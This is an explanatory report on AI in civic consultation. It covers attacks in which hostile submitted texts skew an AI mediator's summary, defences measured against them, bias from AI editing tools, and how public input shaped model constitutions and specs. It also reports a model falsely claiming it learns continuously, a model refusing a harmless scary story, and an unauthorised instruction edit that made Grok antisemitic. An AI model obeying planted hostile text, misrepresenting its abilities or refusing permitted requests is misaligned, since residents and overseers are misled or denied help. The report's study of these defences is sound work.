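The full set of defences cut the failure rate from 57.9% to 20.2% on the one model that received it. A separate reasoning model first screened out suspicious texts, and another step reduced each remaining opinion to a position and a short list of reasons. Finally, the researchers trained the mediator to count the positions and work out the majority before it wrote anything. Screening removed 99% of the hostile texts and no genuine opinions, but on its own it reduced the failure rate only to 47.7%. This suggests that the model was also bad at working out what the majority thought. Training it to reason through the count brought the largest improvement.

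The defence changed the direction of about 15% of statements even when nobody was attacking. Reducing an opinion to a list can also remove a condition, such as a resident's requirement that cameras stay away from clinics. The defence treats any departure from the majority as an error, whereas the Habermas Machine moved its statements towards the minority after receiving critiques. A city that wants common ground would need a defence based on a different rule.

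The tests covered a narrow range of attacks, mostly on small models. They also left out the stage at which participants rank and criticise the drafts, when a small group could reject a bad one. Attackers can study any publicly available screening tool. Gudiño-Rosero suggests writing statements for local groups first and combining them afterwards, which would limit the influence of any one hostile text.

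### AI writing tools and their suppliers

Residents who use AI to polish their comments can introduce a bias without intending to. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine LLMs draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, starting from human-written texts. They instructed the models to preserve the original meaning. They then used software to score each text from 0 (fully against) to 1 (fully in favour) and compared the versions. Every model shifted the opinions expressed in the texts in a consistent direction on some topics, for example towards gun control and against atheism.

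To estimate what this would do to a whole population, Tsirtsis and colleagues turned to a mathematical model. Each person repeatedly updates their opinion by mixing the one they started with and the ones they see around them:

new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average of others' opinions after AI editing

Here λ is the person's stubbornness. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, λ is 0.2, and the AI moves every opinion a tenth of the way towards 1. The first edit turns 0.5 into 0.55, a shift of 0.05. People who read the edited posts become slightly more favourable, and the AI then edits their new posts too. Opinion settles at about 0.64, a shift almost three times as large as the first.

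The editing bias was measured on real texts. The shift in collective opinion comes from the model and from simulations on real social networks, and nobody has observed it in a population. The shift would also be smaller if only some people used the tool. The editing bias alone is enough to concern a city. If a consultation website has a button that improves comments, an AI summariser may receive 5,000 comments already biased by the editing, and checking the summary against those comments would not reveal the bias.

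A supplier can also introduce bias through the instructions it gives a model. The same researchers audited a feature on the social network X that uses its AI model, Grok, to explain posts. On abortion, Grok more often supplied context that agreed with the post when the post was pro-life than when it was pro-choice. The researchers traced the difference to a single guideline X had given the model, which they could do because X had published how the feature worked. A city that buys a closed product may be unable to see such a guideline, or to tell if the supplier changes it during a consultation.

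Cities can avoid some of this dependence. Gudiño-Rosero recommends that citizens control the models that represent them and points to public-interest projects such as Apertus, a model from two Swiss universities. A city with its own copy of such a model could keep the same version throughout a consultation and let others rerun the summary. The city would still need other defences, since Apertus was one of the seven models in the tests of hostile text.

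### The convener and the case against private tools

Conveners run the process, so they can manipulate it without breaking into anything. The process can easily end up supporting a decision the council has already made, as with Bowling Green's riverfront park.

According to Zaghouani's summary, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) argue that faith in technical solutions encourages depoliticisation and disintermediation. Depoliticisation means treating a conflict between interests as a search for the right text. Disintermediation means cutting out the bodies between residents and government, such as unions, parties and tenants' associations. Private tools can then take over part of those bodies' role, and officials can use a report full of residents' opinions to justify what they already meant to do.

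The argument about intermediaries applies even to a tool that works perfectly. Suppose 2,000 tenants tell a city's platform that repairs take too long, and the AI summarises their complaints accurately. A tenants' association with the same 2,000 members could negotiate a deadline, notice when the landlord missed it and campaign against the councillor responsible. If officials stop meeting the association because they hear from tenants directly, the tenants lose power.

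But intermediary bodies can also misrepresent people, as the coalition behind the Bay Area emails did. And a platform doesn't have to replace them. In Taiwan, the Polis results on Uber set the agenda for a meeting with the taxi companies. The danger is greatest when a city treats the platform's output as a reason to skip such a meeting.

Some developers of open tools share the objection to secrecy. Syed and colleagues say that a mediator whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct is unfit for a binding decision even if it performs well, just as an accurate vote count would be if nobody could audit it. They propose that the rule for choosing which arguments people see should be published in advance, use only data that every participant can obtain, and let voters adjust its settings. In their simulations without a coalition, the share of reasons covered by the resulting lists was only about three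 percentage points below that of the best possible selection.

They add that publishing the rule is not enough if one operator runs the only server, because the operator still decides which endorsements enter the database and whose arguments to remove without telling anyone. They propose a network in which participants keep their own copies of the data and run the rule themselves. Few residents would bother, but a local newspaper or a tenants' association could do it for them, which would give intermediary bodies a new role.

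*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) describes a platform whose developers take a more modest approach. They want AI to support participants without replacing them, and they require a person to oversee most AI interventions in live discussions. They consider AI analysis of the results relatively safe. That is reasonable if someone repeats the analysis by another method before the council acts on it, but much less reasonable if the first summary is the only one anyone reads.

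Open code and human oversight address the complaint about secrecy better than the complaint about power, because a council can still choose to ask residents only about issues on which it doesn't mind losing.

### What the safeguards cost

Identity checks are the obvious defence against fake participants. The South Coast agency is considering human verification for every comment. Kelly Hickler, a planning consultant, told Planning Magazine that intrusive checks can put people off, partly because they fear data leaks, and suggested asking only for a ZIP code. This is easy and keeps out careless outsiders, but anyone can look up a local ZIP code.

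A strict identity check can distort the result more than the fraud it prevents. Suppose 1,000 residents respond to a proposal and split evenly, and 100 fake participants all oppose it. Support would appear to be 45%. Requiring identity documents would remove the fakes, but if it also drove away 30% of supporters and 10% of opponents, support would appear to be 44%. This could happen if the proposal mainly helped immigrants who are wary of giving their details to the government. A city could lose fewer residents by having a separate body verify people and pass on only anonymous responses. It could also mail a single-use code to every address, though people without a fixed address would need another way in.

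A California bill, SB 1159, would let public agencies ignore AI-generated comments and make clear that an AI agent is not a member of the public. State senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced it in February 2026. The bill would be difficult to apply, because a resident who writes poor English may use AI to express their own view. Agencies would do better to check whether a real person approved a comment than whether AI wrote it.

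Published logs help with threats from inside the process. Alssadi and colleagues built their simulator to store the list of arguments each voter saw just before voting, a record that auditors of Polis lack. In a real consultation, such a log could also reveal how individuals voted, so a city might have to show the full log only to an independent auditor and publish a version without personal details.

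Two vaping consultations show why outsiders need access to the responses. Maani and Gilmore could not verify the UK government's decision to reject 76% of the responses it received. The technical evidence for rejecting them was strong, but a less scrupulous government could use the same power to discard genuine opposition. The European Union had published the responses to its consultation on a plan that would have made vaping more expensive. According to an opinion piece in The Critic, Clearing The Air, a website about harm reduction, analysed them after a claim that bots had taken part, and found little repeated text and no suspicious surges. The website is not neutral on vaping, and varied wording is weaker evidence of human authors now that LLMs can rephrase a message endlessly, but anyone who doubts its conclusion can repeat the analysis.

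Using more than one AI summariser can protect against tailored attacks, but not against biases the models share. If a city picks the model at random from a large pool, an attacker cannot tailor a hostile text to it. Gudiño-Rosero's defence uses this idea when it condenses opinions. But Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different companies lean in largely similar directions, possibly because they learned from much of the same text. So three summaries that agree may share the same bias. Counting a random sample of the original comments by hand would be a more independent check and would need no supplier.

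## From residents' views to rules for AI systems

A city that has collected its residents' views honestly and summarised them well still has to turn them into rules. Some rules shape how a model behaves, and for these someone must translate residents' everyday language into instructions for software. Others limit where officials may use AI, which requires a council or mayor willing to bind their own staff.

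### Collective Constitutional AI

The best-documented early attempt to give the public a say in a model's behaviour came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project. It builds on Constitutional AI, a training method that uses a written list of principles called a constitution. The model writes two answers to a prompt, an AI judges which one fits a principle better, and training makes answers of that kind more likely. Developers usually write the principles themselves. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, drew them from the public instead:

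1. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography.
2. Participants voted on statements about how an AI should behave, using a version of Polis that made them cast 30 votes before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each.
3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything off topic, which left 275 statements.
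4. They ranked these by Polis's score for shared opinions, which multiplies the groups' rates of agreement, and kept the highest until they had 95 distinct ideas.
5. They merged similar statements and reworded the results as 75 principles. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
6. They trained one model on this public constitution and another on Anthropic's own, keeping everything else the same.

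Huang and colleagues report making many judgement calls in this process. They accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter attracted spam. They assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by then. But hearing of ChatGPT takes much less interest in AI than reading about it and discussing it, so the participants represented Americans who were already following AI.

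Moderation removed about three quarters of the statements people submitted. The researchers rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because their chatbot couldn't report anything. An AI agent with access to email can, so a city asking its residents today would have to treat that statement as a real choice.

The researchers kept 95 ideas because Anthropic's constitution contained that many, and they thought a similar length would make training more likely to work. To pass, a statement needed a score of about 0.72, or roughly 85% support in each of the two groups. Neither "prioritize the interests of the collective" nor "prioritize personal responsibility and individual liberty" passed, so the public constitution contains little about the questions that divided people.

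*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, though the score is a stricter test than a simple majority. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) says the method has no formal guarantees and suggests treating the choice of principles as an election with several winners. Standards such as justified representation could then apply to a constitution as they do to a report.

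### What the public constitution changed

The two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and more often described good behaviour than bad. The models' abilities hardly differed:

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
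| School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, rated by people (Elo points) | 6 | 8 |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine |

The bias test gives a model a question with too little information to answer and checks whether it relies on a stereotype. The drop in bias was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on access. Because the two models differed only in their constitutions, this is good evidence that the constitution's text affected the results.

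People who compared the models' answers for harm found a small difference of 22 Elo points, which means the higher-scoring model would win about 53% of comparisons. But the paper's text calls the score "harmlessness" and its table calls it "harmfulness", so readers can't tell which model did better.

Some of the model's answers show how easily a principle can lose its intended meaning in training. One principle favoured the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". When the researchers asked the publicly trained model whether it could learn new things, it answered "Absolutely!" and said that it was designed to improve continuously. The other model said, more accurately, that it did not learn from its conversations. The people who wrote the original statement probably wanted an AI that improved, but training rewarded the model for claiming to improve. Another principle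 favoured the "least scary" response, and the model trained on it refused a request for a scary story about death.

Huang and colleagues did not measure how closely the model followed each principle, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate this. They also left the model to settle conflicts between principles, such as between being as helpful as possible and being least likely to cause harm. Participants voted without discussion, so the principles mostly reflect raw preferences.

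### OpenAI's collective alignment work

OpenAI asked people to judge answers instead of principles. It publishes the Model Spec, a document that describes how it wants its models to behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. All could read English, and about a third lived in the United States.

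OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure may overstate the Spec's popularity. OpenAI chose the prompts, and it acknowledges that the ranking model had already been trained on data about human preferences. The model may therefore have partly predicted what people like instead of applying the Spec.

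OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording and tested whether it improved agreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes. The researcher noticed that participants would want the AI to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. But no researcher could read a million people's responses this way.

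Company reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. They considered risks that participants had not seen, such as the possibility that a more permissive rule could help someone manipulate voters on a large scale. Such risks are a fair reason not to adopt a crowd's preferences automatically, but the public's role was therefore only advisory. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

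OpenAI said that the adopted changes would appear in the next version of the Spec. Its account describes edits to a document but does not compare models trained before and after them, so it is weaker evidence of a change in behaviour than the Anthropic experiment. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. It also introduces test scenarios on which newer models comply more often than older ones, but does not separate the effect of public input from that of better training.

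Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published a follow-up, *CoVal*, which records what the same participants wanted from each answer. After cleaning, the data contained about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. They also made a shorter version with up to four highly rated, non-conflicting criteria per prompt.

One prompt came from a manager who thought women too emotional to lead and wanted a legal way to avoid hiring them. Some people wanted the model to state a clear moral objection, while others wanted a neutral tone without scolding. The short version includes neither view. It is easier to use, but someone who read only that version would not know that people had disagreed. Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

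The researchers tested the criteria on new answers with 982 people, some of whom had not taken part before. A given person preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings, the scores put about 75% of pairs of answers in the same order as the combined ranking. The criteria therefore predict a group's average preference better than an individual's.

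Cities that use other suppliers may have less information about how their models are meant to behave. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) listed no detailed specification for the models of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. A city that bought one of these models could test its behaviour but could not compare residents' wishes with what the developer intended.

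### Translating one sentence

Suppose 90% of participants in a city's consultation agree with the statement "The city's assistant should not take sides on a planning dispute," and the city wants its chatbot to follow that rule. A developer has applied to build a six-storey block of flats on a car park.

| Stage | What the city produces | What can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | "The assistant should not take sides on a planning dispute" | Different people may have agreed with it for different reasons |
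| Instruction | "Until the council decides, explain the application, the rules and the main arguments on each side. Do not recommend a decision. Correct factual errors, whoever makes them." | The drafter adds details that nobody voted on |
| Test case | A resident asks if the block would shade her garden. The official study says it would, from October to February | The city tests only the problems it thought of |
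| Measure | The share of answers that report the study's finding and recommend nothing | An average can hide failures that all affect one side |

The first problem is that "not taking sides", as used in the statement, has several meanings. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes three ways a model can respect a range of views. It can present the spectrum of reasonable answers, adopt whichever perspective a user asks for, or give answers in the same proportions as opinion in the population. Under the third approach, if 70% of residents opposed the block, about 70% of the assistant's answers would lean against it. Few people who voted for neutrality would have wanted that. Some voters may have meant only that the city should stop favouring developers.

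The city could train a model on the statement, as Anthropic did, by telling it to choose the response that least takes sides. A refusal to discuss the block would probably be chosen in every comparison. When the researchers asked the model trained on Anthropic's own constitution whether the moon landing was faked, it similarly said it had no view.

Most cities would find it far cheaper to write an instruction that the chatbot reads before every conversation. In OpenAI's system, instructions from an organisation that builds on a model can override the model's default behaviour but not the company's fixed safety rules. The instruction in the table would therefore need no training. It is also more specific than the statement, which should help, since research that *C3AI* cites found that specific principles gave finer control over behaviour than general ones. But the drafter has to decide every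 added detail. For example, the instruction doesn't yet specify whether the assistant may help a resident write an objection. Helping both supporters and opponents seems neutral, but some voters might think the assistant should help neither.

The question about the garden tests whether the assistant can tell a fact from an opinion. If it answers that people disagree about the shade, it stays neutral but misleads the person who asked. A city should include questions like this from both sides, such as one from a supporter who wrongly believes that all the flats will be affordable.

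To measure compliance, the city could write 100 pairs of questions that differ only in whether the person supports or opposes the block. If 190 of the 200 answers pass, compliance is 95%. But if all ten failures are in answers to opponents, the rate is 100% for supporters and 90% for opponents, and the assistant has broken the rule despite its high overall score. The city should publish the two rates separately. Even an assistant with a perfect score on 100 questions could still have a true failure rate of about 3%, or 300 bad answers in 10,000 conversations.

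The simplest and most useful check would be for the city to show a sample of the assistant's answers to people who voted for the statement and ask whether those answers match what they had in mind.

### Washington, D.C.

In Washington, residents' input was meant to guide the government's use of AI. The online platform Deliberation.io presented participants with one main question, according to StateScoop: "How much should DC Government be involved in supporting AI innovation?" This question is about how much to support an industry, so an answer would not establish whether an agency may use AI to decide who gets a housing benefit.

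The clearest published findings come from the July 2025 listening session, where residents asked for plain language, data privacy, and a single way into government services. The D.C. Office of the Chief Technology Officer promised to share a summary with the city's advisory group on AI values, use the findings to guide spending on AI and web portals, and keep asking residents for their views through the platform. It also promised to base all uses of AI on the city's six AI values.

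Mayor Muriel Bowser had set those values by order in February 2024, more than a year before the session. According to *DC's AI Values*, from the DC Office of the Chief Technology Officer, an agency must check any AI tool against them before using it and document the result. The values cover benefit to residents, safety and equity, accountability, transparency, sustainability, and privacy and cybersecurity. The agency must also explain how it will tell people that they are dealing with an AI.

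These conditions do restrict the use of AI, but they did not come from residents' deliberation, and the November 2025 slides report no change to them because of what residents said. The effect officials describe is on spending. The agenda for the November meeting where they presented the findings allowed five minutes for the recap and 30 for officials to present a procurement handbook and a workforce plan. Officials had not set an end date for the platform's trial by then, so the rules could still change.

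### Amsterdam

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich worked with Amsterdam on a process that produced much more specific limits. *Discussing AI and Ethics with Local Communities* (Fontes and Jansen, 2025) describes an online survey with 331 complete responses and workshops with 30 people in September 2023. The workshops focused on older residents and representatives of youth organisations, whom consultations often miss.

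Workshop participants filled in the survey and could revise their answers during the session. They then used cards to work through three systems: air-quality monitoring, digital identity on public transport, and video surveillance. For each system, they discussed what data the city would collect, who would benefit and what safeguards it would need.

Between 94% and 96% of survey respondents accepted air-quality sensors in public spaces, but respondents widely rejected facial recognition and surveillance in residential areas. The workshops also produced red lines, meaning uses that participants would not accept whatever the benefit. These included sensors in private or semi-private spaces and systems that predict crime for the police. Participants also opposed paying people to accept a technology, because they thought such payments could be discriminatory.

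A red line is easier to turn into a rule than a general wish for trustworthy AI, because an official can check, for example, whether a proposed sensor would be in a private courtyard. The process also brought out reasons that a yes-or-no poll would miss. For instance, respondents did not think a use of data was acceptable just because it was legal, and cared more about consent and who would hold the data.

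But Fontes and Jansen acknowledge that the survey sample did not fully represent the city, and one third of participants did not know about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. They also say that such a process has no built-in link to policy, and they report no rule that Amsterdam adopted as a result. The city already had a public register of its algorithms and procedures for checking them for bias. Evaluations found that when Amsterdam had consulted residents on such policies, it often did so late and mainly to legitimise them.

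### Whether a city has built residents' views into an AI system

The published accounts from Washington and Amsterdam do not describe either city using its residents' views to train or configure an AI system. Liverpool's charter guides the officials who approve AI projects, and Snohomish County's recommendations are advice to its council. Anthropic and OpenAI have incorporated public input into rules for models, but neither was working for a city or drawing on one city's residents.

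An example may still exist elsewhere, since a small town could paste residents' recommendations into its chatbot's instructions without announcing it. But in late 2026, supporters of the idea were mostly still planning. In September, the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for public deliberation on AI, was designing a toolkit for community assemblies. In November, Tang (2026), in *AI to Amplify Civic Participation*, urged New York to start by adopting a listening tool like Polis. Tang wants AI to connect residents with the city workers who can solve their problems, so the proposal is more about reaching officials than setting a model's values.

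For a first attempt, a city could take an existing chatbot, ask a random sample of residents about a few real conversations, write the chatbot's instructions in public and test the result. Residents could then judge whether the chatbot had improved, which would be hard if the city had produced only a list of values.

### Who may revise the rules

Residents' opinions and the software will both change. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists frequent shifts in public opinion among the problems in OpenAI's earlier experiments with public input. A rule that changed with every shift would be useless to officials, but one that never changed would soon represent only the people who took part in the first consultation.

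The existing arrangements leave revision of the rules to whoever runs the system. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final version. In Washington, a mayoral order created the values, and a group that includes members of the public advises on refining them. The public members' terms end on 31 December 2026, but the mayor can dismiss them at any time, including for objecting to how the mayor's own agencies use AI.

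In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose drafting, testing and revising a model's constitution in repeated rounds, and marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. This approach would suit a city well. In Snohomish County, a requirement to tell residents when they are dealing with an AI could count as settled, while the error rate at which the county should switch a system off would be contested. Officials would know from the "contested" label not to treat the rate they had chosen as the will of the community, and the next group of residents would know where to start.

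An elected council is the best body to approve changes to the rules, because voters can remove its members. It could review the rules on a fixed schedule, consult a new random sample of residents each time, and publish every version with the reasons for each change. Staff would need the power to fix a dangerous fault at once, but their changes could expire after a month or two unless the council confirmed them.

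The city must also control who can edit the instructions. In July 2025, an unauthorised change to the instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to make frequent antisemitic comments, according to GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*. A supplier can also change a chatbot's behaviour by updating the underlying model, even if the city's instructions stay the same. The city's contract should therefore require the supplier to give notice of every update, and the city should repeat its tests after each one.

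### Rights that a majority cannot override

Some rules are not open to a local vote. In *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that schools could not force children to salute the flag, and wrote that fundamental rights "may not be submitted to vote". This applies however representative or thoughtful the voters are, so an assembly chosen by lot has no more power than a council to take away someone's rights.

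Due process is one such limit. Suppose 85% of a city's residents want an AI system to stop welfare payments as soon as it suspects fraud. Under *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the government must give recipients a hearing before it ends their benefits, so the city could use the system to flag cases but not to stop payments before a hearing. The US Constitution also guarantees equal protection of the laws, and federal law requires local governments to make their services accessible to disabled people. In the European Union, the GDPR gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to have a machine alone make decisions that significantly affect them.

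Rights of this kind set a minimum, and residents can ask for more. The EU's AI Act bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on their profile or personality. Amsterdam's participants opposed a broader range of predictive systems for law enforcement. The city could adopt this broader rule for its own departments, though it has less control over the national police. In the United States, a state legislature can override many local rules, including ones that protect residents more than state law does.

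Public opinion often supports rights. In the CoVal data, participants on average did not want a model to help the manager avoid hiring women, even by legal means. But women's protection from discrimination cannot depend on how a sample of 1,000 people votes.

These limits would also apply to the neutral planning assistant. If the application were for a home for disabled people instead of a block of flats, some neighbours might object to who would live there. The federal Fair Housing Act forbids a city from refusing permission for that reason. An assistant that presented the objection as one side of a reasonable debate would follow its instruction but mislead residents about the law. The instruction therefore needs an exception for legal rights, and residents need to know about that exception before they vote. The city's lawyers could publish a list of legally ruled-out options, citing the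 relevant law for each, so that officials could not dismiss recommendations they disliked by appealing vaguely to rights.
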